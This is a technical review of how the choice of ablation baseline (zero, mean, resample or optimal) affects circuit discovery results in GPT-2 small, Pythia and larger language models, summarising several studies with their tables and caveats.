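Li and Janson search for a separate circuit for each baseline. They represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges and look for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's predictions when they ablate all the others. They do this for the indirect object task and for Greater-Than, a task with prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 12.

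They compare mean ablation, optimal ablation, random resampling and paired resampling, and call the last of these counterfactual ablation. For indirect objects, the paired prompt replaces the original names with random distinct ones. For Greater-Than, the first year in the paired prompt ends in "01", so every later ending is equally valid.

The search method assigns each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. In each training step, it keeps some edges, ablates others, and mixes the real value with the replacement for a few. The gradient for a mixed edge shows whether more of the real value would lower the loss, and the method adjusts the edge's probability accordingly. By the end, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1.

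The search also applies a penalty for every edge, so it keeps an edge roughly when ablating it would raise the loss by more than that penalty. If the baseline's replacement values do extra damage unrelated to the information they remove, the search will keep more edges and the circuit will be larger.

The table compares the resulting circuits with random circuits of similar size (400 to 500 edges for the indirect object task and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than). The loss is the KL divergence from the full model.

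| Baseline | Indirect objects, found | Indirect objects, random | Greater-Than, found | Greater-Than, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Random resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Paired resample | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |
| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |

(For this comparison, Li and Janson trained the optimal constants for only 200 steps instead of the usual 10,000, which probably explains why paired resampling comes out ahead on Greater-Than. In their full experiments, optimal ablation gave the lowest loss on both tasks.)

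Random resampling produces 6.7 times the loss of mean ablation on the indirect object task, but only 1.7 times on Greater-Than. Li and Janson attribute the difference to the prompts. Greater-Than prompts share one sentence template, so they differ only in the noun and the years. Indirect object prompts use several templates, so a randomly chosen donor prompt may have a different word at almost every position. Replacing activations then inserts the wrong grammar as well as the wrong names.

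Paired resampling uses donors with the same template as the original, and its loss on indirect objects is about a ninth of the loss for random resampling. The difference between these two kinds of resampling is far larger than the difference between paired resampling and the mean. The choice of donor can therefore matter more than whether the experimenter resamples or averages, so "resample ablation" is too vague a description of a baseline.

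The choice of template may also explain why paired resampling does less damage than the mean here, although Miller and colleagues found that resampling lowered the score. Li and Janson compute one mean for each position over prompts from all the templates, which removes the differences in grammar that Wang and colleagues' separate means preserve. The studies also use different scores, so they may rank the baselines differently.

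Changing the names in the reference distribution had much less effect when single components were ablated. Li and Janson computed means over ordinary indirect object prompts and over edited prompts with unrelated names. The average damage from ablating one of the 156 heads and MLPs was 0.0405 with ordinary prompts and 0.0412 with edited ones. But most of these components matter little for the task, so the average could barely move even if the damage changed a lot for the few heads that detect the repeated name.

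Larger circuits reduce the loss but don't remove the differences between baselines. With 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation is 32% lower than under paired resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. These figures imply that the loss under random resampling is about three times the loss under mean ablation. A search for the smallest circuit below a fixed loss will therefore need more edges with random resampling than with mean ablation.

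The search method also has a large effect on circuit size. With paired resampling, Li and Janson found a circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss had about 800 edges. If two published circuits differ this much in size, the difference could come from the search method, the baseline or both.

#### Is the published circuit close to the best of its size?

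The gap in loss between Wang and colleagues' circuit and its best competitors depends strongly on the baseline. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with as many edges as theirs has a 29% lower loss. Under the other three baselines, circuits with fewer edges have losses 84% to 85% lower. On the Greater-Than task, the best competitor's loss is 42% lower than the published circuit's under optimal ablation and 70% to 84% lower under the others.

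Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. Both published circuits came from detailed studies of the model, so they presumably contain the important components, and a good baseline should give them good scores. On this view, the other baselines lower the circuits' scores through spoofing.

The smaller gap under optimal ablation may also come partly from how its constants are tuned. Wang and colleagues chose their heads using the logit difference, while the search minimises the KL divergence, so we would expect the circuits it finds to have a lower divergence than the published one. Optimal ablation tunes its constants to lower the same divergence, which may give the published circuit some of the advantage that the searched circuits already have.

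A related worry is that tuned constants might produce the behaviour by themselves. The random circuits in the table show that they don't, since their loss with tuned constants is 2.723, against 0.176 for the circuit from the search. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search adjusts the edges and constants together and so could find combinations that happen to work, which a random choice of edges would probably miss.

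#### Zeros need far more heads than means

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) compares zero ablation with mean ablation in GPT-2 small. The researchers want to cut the model down to a small, fast network that does one task. Starting from the last layer, they ablate one head at a time and measure how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If it rises by less than a threshold, they delete the head. They can also prune the MLPs this way. Mean ablation replaces a deleted component with a constant vector, while zero ablation replaces it with nothing.

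They test indirect object identification, Greater-Than and acronym completion, where "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" should continue with "O". At the same threshold, mean ablation generally gives a smaller circuit than zero ablation on all three tasks. They attribute this to zeroing disrupting later components, so that each deletion has a larger effect.

The difference is very large for acronyms. With mean ablation, the method could delete 33% of the parameters (excluding token embeddings) and the model still got every validation prompt right. Only two of the 144 heads remained, along with all the MLPs. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the method deleted more than about 20%. The heads hold a third of these parameters, so about 58 would remain if the deleted 20% consisted entirely of heads. We should expect roughly this number, because the method deleted the unimportant heads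 before it reached the MLPs.

Zero ablation also gave results that varied more between runs and were sometimes misleading. On Greater-Than, accuracy rose to 100% when about half the network was ablated, and approached 100% again when almost all of it was. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that the network was answering "99" every time, which is always a valid later year. The KL divergence from the original model would still be large, so a nearly empty network can look faithful if it is judged by accuracy alone.

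### Which heads the circuit contains

A larger circuit could contain the smaller one plus extra components, or consist of different components altogether. To distinguish these cases, we need to know which components are in the circuit found with each baseline.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared the heads they kept with the published circuit for each task. The table gives their results for mean ablation, averaged over five runs.

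| Task | What they pruned | Accuracy | Published heads kept | Other heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | heads | 100% | 57% | 6.0% |
| Indirect objects | heads and MLPs | 96.5% | 36% | 1.0% |
| Greater-Than | heads | 100% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Greater-Than | heads and MLPs | 99.8% | 25% | 0% |
| Acronyms | heads | 99.9% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Acronyms | heads and MLPs | 78.6% | 40% | 0.6% |

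The pruned networks contain few heads from outside the published circuits, but they leave out many of the published ones. On the indirect object task, they keep about 15 of the 26 published heads when pruning is limited to heads, and about 9 when it includes MLPs. García-Carrasco and colleagues give two main reasons for the omissions: some published heads contribute very little, and a head that matters under resampling may be replaceable by its mean. They also point to differences in the score and in the order of ablation.

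Their prompts may be just as important. They used only one indirect object template, "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", in which the first name is always the repeated one. If they took a separate mean at each position, the means would preserve the repeated name's position, the problem that ABC prompts avoid, and the network would not need to detect the repetition. The 11 or more missing heads are therefore weak evidence that the published circuit contains unnecessary heads.

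Across the range of thresholds, the heads selected with zero ablation generally matched the published circuits less well than those selected with mean ablation. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zero ablation also selects heads that support the circuit without doing the task themselves. In the acronym task, for example, heads outside the published circuit supply information about token positions. Zero and mean ablation also give different results about positions in X-Proportion. But the closer match doesn't prove that mean ablation selects the right heads. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by resampling, which preserves constants as mean ablation does, so the comparison favours mean ablation from the start.

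Factual recall gives clearer evidence that the baseline can change which component looks most important. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the first MLP ranked first under resampling but ninth under zero ablation. A circuit made of the top five layers would therefore include it under resampling and omit it under zero ablation.

They then varied what the donor had in common with the original prompt. Some donors shared its subject, such as the company or person the fact was about, and others shared its relation, such as being a citizen of somewhere. The numbers below are average squared changes in the answer's score, scaled by its variance as before.

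| Component | Donor differs in both | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| Attention in layer 9 | 0.067 | 0.014 | little change |

The first MLP seems to carry mainly the relation, and the attention layer mainly the subject. Resampling from a donor with the same relation cuts the MLP's apparent importance by more than half. In the main experiment, the MLP's score under zero ablation works out to about 0.08. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the donor can change the score as much as switching from resampling to zero ablation.

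How closely the prompts matched in other respects mattered less. Guo and colleagues usually chose from the ten most similar prompts, but the main rankings were stable when they used the single nearest prompt, one of the nearest hundred or a random one instead.

They also checked whether the wrong content from the first MLP passed directly along the residual stream to the output. When they held the late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs, 82% of the squared change disappeared. Most of the change therefore comes from later layers turning the replaced content into a wrong answer. This makes it less likely that the high rank under resampling is only an artefact of adding a foreign vector to the stream.

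Layer 9 attention has a more stable ranking on the indirect object task. Guo and colleagues ranked it near the top by resampling. It also ranked near the top under two methods that don't replace activations. One measures what a component writes directly towards the answer, and the other estimates the component's effect from gradients. Layer 9 contains several of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including Name Mover 9.9. So the strongest components on this task can rank highly under several methods, even though the ranks of other components change.

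For GPT-2 small, there is good evidence that the baseline changes a circuit's score and how large the circuit must be to reach a given loss. There is also evidence that zero ablation changes which components are in the circuit, because it adds components that supply constants and can miss ones that carry content. The evidence that mean and resample ablation select different components is weaker. Li and Janson found large differences in loss between circuits of the same size, but these could arise even if the circuits had the same edges. A direct test would run one search several times with each baseline on the same prompts, then compare circuits of equal size. If circuits from different baselines overlap less than circuits from repeated runs with the same baseline, then the baseline changes which components are selected.

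## Pythia and larger language models: which conclusions survive a change of baseline

For the five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran part of the test that is missing for GPT-2 small. They searched for each circuit three times, always with resample ablation, and then tested the circuits with zero and mean ablation too. Their results show how well circuits found with resample ablation hold up under zero and mean ablation, but not which circuits a search with either of those baselines would have found.

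Circuit searches on different prompts often return different edges, and researchers tend to read this as a sign of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose main interest wasn't baselines, tested this interpretation by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words in the prompts were. If the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism, a circuit found on rare words should work better on them than a circuit found on common words does.

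### The copying task and the 75 circuits

The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. Each prompt has 21 tokens: five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version with two words instead of five, "lamp river stone cloud paper lamp river" should continue with "stone". The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words at the end with other random words, which leaves no pattern to continue.

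Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. The main experiments use four bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition draws from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They used three sets of prompts for each combination of five models and five conditions, which gave them 75 circuits.

The four larger models get at least 92.9% of the full task right in every band. Pythia-70m gets between 30% and 67%, depending on the band, so its results are harder to interpret.

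The circuits differ between bands only slightly more than they differ between repeated searches. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap is 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. An overlap of 0.37 between a resampling circuit and a mean-ablation circuit in this model would therefore be almost no evidence that the baseline matters.

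To test what the differing edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues first ran only the edges common to all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the rest of one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Edges specialised for rare words should help much more with rare words than with common ones.

(They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But the reported gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the added set seems to be everything in the circuit outside the core.)

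### Accuracy under the three baselines

The table gives percentage accuracy when only the core or only the circuit runs normally and the baseline replaces everything else. For zero ablation, it gives the range across the bands where accuracy is still measurably above zero.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Core, resample | Circuit, resample | Core, mean | Circuit, mean | Circuit, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
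| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 30 | 42 | 32 | 43 | 13 to 61 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 62 | 92 | 28 | 68 | 2 to 25 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 51 | 96 | at most 0.5 | 36 | below 0.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 42 | 93 | at most 0.5 | 43 | below 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 12 | 88 | at most 0.5 | 14 | below 0.4 |

(Most of the mean-ablation figures for single models are approximate. They follow from the reported ranges and from the gain in accuracy when the rest of the circuit joins the core.)

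The Pythia-410m circuits appear nearly complete under resample ablation, but they get about a third of the prompts right under mean ablation and almost none under zero ablation.

The collapse in the three larger models under zero ablation is what we would expect if the effects of removing thousands of small constants add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly explain that zeroing so many edges produces activations unlike any the model normally has.

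They also ran a coarser test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This sets far fewer edges to zero, and the three larger models keep 35% to 90% accuracy. So zeros don't always destroy the behaviour, and the damage depends on how much of the model they replace. But the coarser test is also more lenient, because it restores working connections that the circuit doesn't include. Even under resampling, it raises the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b from 12% to 97%.

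Under zero ablation, adding the rest of the circuit to the core unexpectedly lowered Pythia-70m's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. With so much of their usual input missing, later layers apparently did worse when they received more of the correct signal.

The full circuits keep some accuracy under mean ablation, but in the three larger models the core alone gets almost nothing right. This may be partly because of how much the clean and corrupted prompts have in common.

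The two prompts are identical for the first 16 tokens, so resampling changes nothing at those positions, as with the matched John-and-Mary prompts. If a connection matters only at the target word, which is the sixth token, the search can drop it without changing the model's output. This could happen, for instance, to a connection that carries information about which word came just before the target.

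Mean ablation does change activations at the sixth token. Bayat Makou and colleagues take the mean at each position over many corrupted prompts with different target words. The average no longer identifies the target, so a circuit that lacks the connection now fails.

The two tests therefore differ both in whether the experimenter averages and in how much the replacement values have in common with the clean prompt. Resampling from an unrelated corrupted prompt would separate these two differences, because it would also replace the target word. If the circuits failed that test as well, the close pairing of prompts would be the main cause.

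The collapse weakens the claim that the core is sufficient by itself, which was only partly true under resampling. It doesn't show that the core is unimportant, because under resampling, running everything except the core gives 0% accuracy in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues base their main sufficiency claim on a larger core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this core closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. That figure also comes from resampling, so the larger core needs a test with unpaired replacement values before anyone can call it sufficient in general.

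### The advantage on a circuit's own words

The main conclusion is that circuits from different bands perform much the same function. Under resampling, the edges outside the core help other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help their own. Under mean ablation, the range is 66% to 96%.

A small advantage remains on the circuit's own band. The next table shows it in percentage points, calculated from the average gains that Bayat Makou and colleagues report.

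| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage is statistically significant in all five models under resampling ($p \le 0.028$) but in none under mean ablation ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.21), and it nearly vanishes under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is probably a by-product of resampling rather than a weak form of real specialisation.

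The evidence for this is limited because only the two smallest models are informative. Under zero ablation, the three larger models get almost nothing right in any band, so their scores are too low to reveal an advantage. The advantage disappears in Pythia-160m and falls by about half in Pythia-70m.

In the larger models, the advantage under mean ablation is two to four times as large as under resampling, but it isn't statistically significant because the results vary more. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare words, without matching word lengths, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model. The data are compatible with no specialisation or with slightly more specialisation than resampling suggests.

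They caution that the core's collapse under mean ablation affects these comparisons, because the gains in the larger models start from almost zero. This changes the percentages but not the average advantage. Let $A_{bb'}$ be the accuracy on band $b'$ of the circuit found on band $b$, and let $K_b$ be the core's accuracy on band $b$. Averaged over the five conditions, the gain on the circuit's own band minus the gain on the others is

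$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_b (A_{bb}-K_b) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b}\sum_{b'\neq b}(A_{bb'}-K_{b'}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_b A_{bb} - \frac{1}{20}\sum_b\sum_{b'\neq b}A_{bb'}.$$

The core's accuracy cancels because each band appears once as a circuit's own band and four times as another circuit's test band. This leaves the full circuits' accuracy on their own bands minus their accuracy on the other bands.

The original conclusion survives in a weaker form under mean ablation. A circuit found on one band still works on the others, but in Pythia-1.4b the gain on those bands is only about two thirds of the gain on the band where the circuit was found, compared with 97% under resampling.

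Bayat Makou and colleagues also report a test in which no circuit runs alone, so the collapse of the circuits can't affect it. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one prompt (the donor) into another and checked whether the model then gave the donor's target word. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the donor came from the same band made almost no difference. But the best layer comes late (in Pythia-410m it is the last of 24), when the model has mostly computed its answer. The swap is therefore better evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands than that it computes the answer in the same way.

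### Subject–verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core of the experiment on a grammatical task. After "the dog near the cats", the verb should be "is" because the subject is singular, although the nearer noun is plural. A prompt counts as correct if the model gives the right verb ("is" or "are") a higher logit than the wrong one. They again searched for 75 circuits by resampling, and their main comparison used three frequency bands matched for word length.

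The circuits kept about 90% to 94% of the full models' accuracy on average. Their advantage on their own band was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Only the largest advantage, in Pythia-410m, was significant after correcting for testing five models.

In Pythia-410m, the advantage fell from 1.9 points under resampling to 0.2 under zero ablation and about zero under mean ablation. This looks like the same by-product of resampling as in the copying task, but Bayat Makou and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. In their direct comparisons, resampling did not differ significantly from zero ablation ($p = 0.22$), and its difference from mean ablation ($p = 0.037$) was not significant after the correction.

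If a result is significant under one baseline but not under another, that alone doesn't show that the baselines disagree. The same caution applies to the mean-ablation results in the copying task.

There was also little left to measure. Circuit accuracy under zero ablation was 33% to 51%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two verbs at random. Under mean ablation, adding the edges outside the core raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

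Resampling produced even lower scores when the experimenters removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running. Accuracy fell below 1%, although a model with no information about the subject should get about half the prompts right, so something must have pushed the model towards the wrong verb. It could be the corrupted prompt, which would make this a case of spoofing, or the noun next to the verb, which always differs in number from the subject.

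### A control with two known rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a synthetic task with two rules, because a failure to find specialisation means little if the method couldn't have detected it. Each model has four layers, four attention heads per layer, and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

Each prompt contains a start marker, a cue, six random symbols, and one of those six symbols again as a query. Under the first cue, the model must answer with the symbol that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the second cue, it must instead look up the query in a fixed table that it memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

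Seven of the ten models learned both rules with over 99% accuracy. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked with mean ablation whether the rules used different components. They replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the last three layers with means, and separately did the same for the MLPs. The results for one model were:

| Components ablated | Accuracy on copying | Accuracy on the memorised table |
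|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Attention heads, last three layers | 0% | 100% |
| MLPs, last three layers | 99% | 20% |

Six of the seven models passed this check. In the seventh, the memorised rule also needed attention, so the researchers excluded it.

They then searched for circuits in the six models by resampling, as in Pythia. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. Adding the edges outside the core to improve accuracy on one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other (average transfer $-5.6\%$). In the copying task, transfer between word bands was at least 81% under resampling.

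The control shows that the method can detect two separate mechanisms with resample ablation. Mean ablation appears only in the preliminary check, and the reported control doesn't use zero ablation, so the control doesn't show that the transfer test would still detect specialisation with either baseline. This matters most for zero ablation in the larger Pythia models, where the absence of an advantage is uninformative.

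Mean and resample ablation both indicate that the two rules use different parts of the network. This result somewhat supports the algorithmic side of the contrast, but it comes from the preliminary check, which removes components from an intact model, whereas the circuit test runs a circuit alone. The difference between the rules is also so large that even a fairly crude test should find it.

### Removing circuits from models with billions of parameters

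In larger models, baselines agree most in experiments that remove a small part and leave the rest intact. Li and Subramani removed circuits from versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 to test whether a circuit is specific to its task. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and two sets of general knowledge questions.

To build a circuit, they score every component on each of 1,000 prompts and list the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of these lists. They repeat this with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components.

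They then zero the circuit and measure how much accuracy drops on its own task. From this they subtract the average drop on the same task when they zero each of the other five tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means the task's own circuit matters about as much to it as the other five do on average.

| Units in the circuit | Difference, first scoring method | Difference, second scoring method |
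|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

So circuits of whole components were barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons were much more specific. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and found that their conclusions still held.

The component circuits for different tasks share many MLPs. Later layers may need the constant part of an MLP's output whatever the task, so zeroing the MLP could make the circuits look unspecific even if the varying part served only one task. This check addresses that possibility, because the circuits should then have looked specific under mean ablation.

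The conclusion is about which type of circuit is more specific. The types differ by more than 20 points, so a moderate change in the size of each drop wouldn't reverse their order. Resampling could still give a different answer, because it would also keep whatever is common to all prompts for a task.

The choice of baseline may also matter less than the choice of scoring method. Li and Subramani scored components in two ways, both based on the difference between clean and corrupted activations. In these models, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The average overlap was 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the first method's circuits for different tasks.

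#### Five heads in Llama-3.1-8B

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that zero and mean ablation agree for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and this agreement extends beyond GSM8K. The researchers found these heads without testing each of the model's 1,024 heads separately. They zeroed 100 different sets of heads, measured the GSM8K score each time, and used a regression to work out which heads were responsible for the drops in score.

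| Test | Drop with zeros, points | Drop with means, points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Either baseline supports the conclusion that these heads matter for mathematics but hardly matter for the general tests. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6 points on average.

The agreement makes sense given what the most important heads do. Zeroing only two of them lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier work on the same model found that one of these two heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The numbers differ from prompt to prompt, so both baselines remove the information about them.

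We expect more disagreement about another group, which the researchers call universal heads. Zeroing just one of these, head 29 in layer 1, lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on the general tests. The model then repeats a single sentence or prints strings of punctuation.

Another universal head, in the first layer, attends almost entirely to the marker that begins the input. Its output probably varies little, in which case mean ablation would do much less damage than zero ablation. The researchers filtered out the universal heads before choosing their five, and they made the comparison with mean ablation only on those five. The comparison therefore covers only heads where the linear account already predicts that the baselines will agree.

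### Circuits for adapting a model to a new language

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in one experiment in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They wanted to adapt Llama models to Indonesian regional languages with little labelled text. They found the heads that the model uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then trained little besides those heads on the new language.

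Their prompts are ordinary sentences with no obvious corrupted versions, so they split each head's output into an average $\mu$ and a remainder $\delta(x)$. They compute $\mu$ from Indonesian examples, with equal numbers for each sentiment label so that it doesn't favour one. They then select heads whose $\delta(x)$ pushes the model towards the correct label.

The resulting circuits contain on average about 63 of 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows two tests on Indonesian with mean ablation. The first keeps only the circuit's heads and measures how much of the full model's accuracy remains. The second removes those heads and measures the percentage of accuracy lost.

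| Model | Heads chosen | Accuracy kept with only these heads | Accuracy lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | circuit | 81% | 53% |
| Llama 1B | random, outside the circuit | 43% | 14% |
| Llama 3B | circuit | 73% | 54% |
| Llama 3B | random, outside the circuit | 38% | 4% |

When Nur'aini and colleagues switched to zero ablation, the results of keeping only the selected heads became more variable. Some sets of heads preserved much of the accuracy when kept alone, even though removing them did little harm. But in both models, removing the circuit still did more damage on average than removing any comparison group. Nur'aini and colleagues therefore treat removal as the more informative test under zero ablation.

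The number of ablated heads may explain why. Removing the circuit replaces 12% of the heads in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, while keeping only the circuit replaces the other 88% and 92%.

The selection method also favours mean ablation. Nur'aini and colleagues choose heads by $\delta(x)$, the part of a head's output that mean ablation removes. The resulting circuit may therefore leave out heads that matter only for their constant output.

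In these larger models, conclusions from removing a few heads or a circuit mostly hold whether the baseline is zeros or means, while scores from running a circuit alone are much less stable. Park and colleagues' pilot on a reasoning model is an exception, since the two groups of heads they removed looked different with zeros but almost the same with means. These results also provide little evidence about resampling, because the removal experiments in Gemma, Llama and Qwen compare only zeros and means.

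### The missing side-by-side test

None of these four studies compares all three baselines on an algorithmic model and a language model doing the same task. The claimed contrast between the two kinds of model therefore comes from separate experiments, which also differ in their tasks, scores, search methods and the share of the model ablated.

The contrast between algorithmic models and language models usually combines a difference in task with a difference in model, and the Pythia results separate the two. Copying a word from a random sequence is as formally defined as adding modulo 113. The experimenter knows exactly how the prompts are generated and can sample as many as needed, so choosing a typical text isn't difficult. Yet the same circuits in Pythia-410m score 96%, 36% or almost 0%, depending on the baseline. A formal task therefore isn't enough to make the baselines agree when a language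 model performs it.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from training on general text. The test replaces about 95% of Pythia-410m's 80,581 edges, and a small network might also give conflicting results if an experimenter replaced the same share of its edges.

The control models of Bayat Makou and colleagues could help answer this, because the first of their two rules is the copying computation that the Pythia models perform. One could train similar networks on that rule alone, give them and Pythia prompts with the same structure, and search for circuits several times with each baseline. Both sets of searches would need to use the same type of donor prompt and ablate similar shares of the edges. If the baselines then agreed in the small networks and disagreed in Pythia, that would be direct evidence for the contrast between algorithmic and language models.

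## When baselines disagree: finding the cause

Until someone runs that comparison, researchers who get different results from two baselines have to look for the cause in the network they are studying. The table lists four likely causes in the order to check them, starting with the one that needs no further ablations. More than one can apply to the same network.

| Possible cause | Sign | Control |
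|---|---|---|
| Large constant output | Zero ablation does far more damage than mean and resample ablation, which roughly agree | Measure the size of the mean vector |
| Off-distribution damage | The same replacement also does damage in components that shouldn't matter, or on unrelated tasks | Ablate matched random components |
| Misleading signal from the resampled input | Resampling does more damage than the mean, and the result depends on the donor | Use several donors |
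| Self-repair | Ablating one component does little damage under any baseline | Ablate the component and its possible backups together |

### Errors that look like a baseline effect

Two results can also differ because one of the ablations has a bug. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and multiplies them all by one matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Each head has its own slice of numbers only before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes existing code that zeroed a slice after the multiplication, which removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the effects of this ablation and the correct one correlated at only 0.057 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A short test can catch this error by checking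 that the ablation changes only the chosen head's slice of the matrix's input.

The choice of score can also hide differences between baselines. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. An ablation could still lower the log-probability of the right answer, so that score would reveal differences that accuracy hides.

### A large constant output

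Zero ablation removes a component's mean output $\mu$ and mean ablation keeps it, so the first measurement is the size of $\mu$ relative to the typical size of $\delta(x)$, the part that varies. This takes one pass over the reference prompts. A large $\mu$ matters only if later layers read it, so it helps to also measure $\mu$ along the directions they read.

To confirm the cause, one can remove only the constant, replacing the component's output $a(x)$ with $a(x) - \mu$. If the resulting damage is about equal to the difference in damage between zero and mean ablation, the constant explains the disagreement. The same test would help with the pilot by Park and colleagues, in which zero ablation separated two groups of heads and mean ablation barely did.

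*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* seems to link disagreement directly to the size of the mean. The study covers seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena, and defines a unit as a single coordinate of the residual stream at one layer. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units and measured how much worse the model became at preferring the grammatical sentence in 500 new pairs. They then correlated the drops in performance under zero ablation with those under mean ablation.

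| Models | Correlation between zero and mean ablation |
|---|---|
| Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| Gemma | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) | 0.541 |

In the five models with the highest correlations, the means were between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 in size, whereas in GPT-2 they were often well away from zero.

However, the researchers describe their mean, $m$, as the average activation of all units in all layers at the last token of 500 grammatical sentences, and they set every selected unit to $m$. Taken literally, this gives one number for each model and phenomenon, whereas ordinary mean ablation sets each unit to its own average. The description may be imprecise, because the researchers also say they want to replace a unit's activation with its typical value, which would require a separate average for each unit. But the tiny values of $m$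 fit the literal reading, because positive and negative activations largely cancel when averaged over tens of thousands of units.

On that reading, zero and mean ablation were almost the same operation in those five models. The lower correlation in GPT-2 shows that the replacement value matters, but $m$ may be as unusual a value for a particular unit as zero is, so the correlation isn't clean evidence about what happens when mean ablation preserves a large constant.

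### An induction feature with and without a source

A forum post from 2026 describes a case in which the choice of baseline determined whether there was a circuit at all. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2 2B. The autoencoder, a second network, rewrote the layer's activations as 16,384 features, only a few of which were active at once. The researcher wanted a feature for induction, which means predicting B after a sequence such as "A B ... A", and scored each feature by how much more active it was on 2,000 such sequences than on matched controls. The top feature seemed to detect the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

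To find where this feature came from, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed.

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looked like the main source of the feature's activation, and its confidence interval did not overlap with head 6's. The researcher had half drafted a report of a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation. None of these heads lowered the feature's activation when mean-ablated. But ablating head 6 lowered another induction-related feature in this layer by about 30% under both baselines.

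The author blames off-distribution damage. The model never saw a head output exactly zero in training, so a zero may change later activations unpredictably.

That may be right, but a large constant output from head 3 would produce the same numbers. The autoencoder reads the residual stream just after layer 12, so head 3's output reaches it directly. If head 3 always writes about the same amount along the direction that activates the feature, zero ablation lowers the activation and mean ablation leaves it almost unchanged. Measuring head 3's mean output along that direction would help to decide between the two explanations, but the author doesn't report it.

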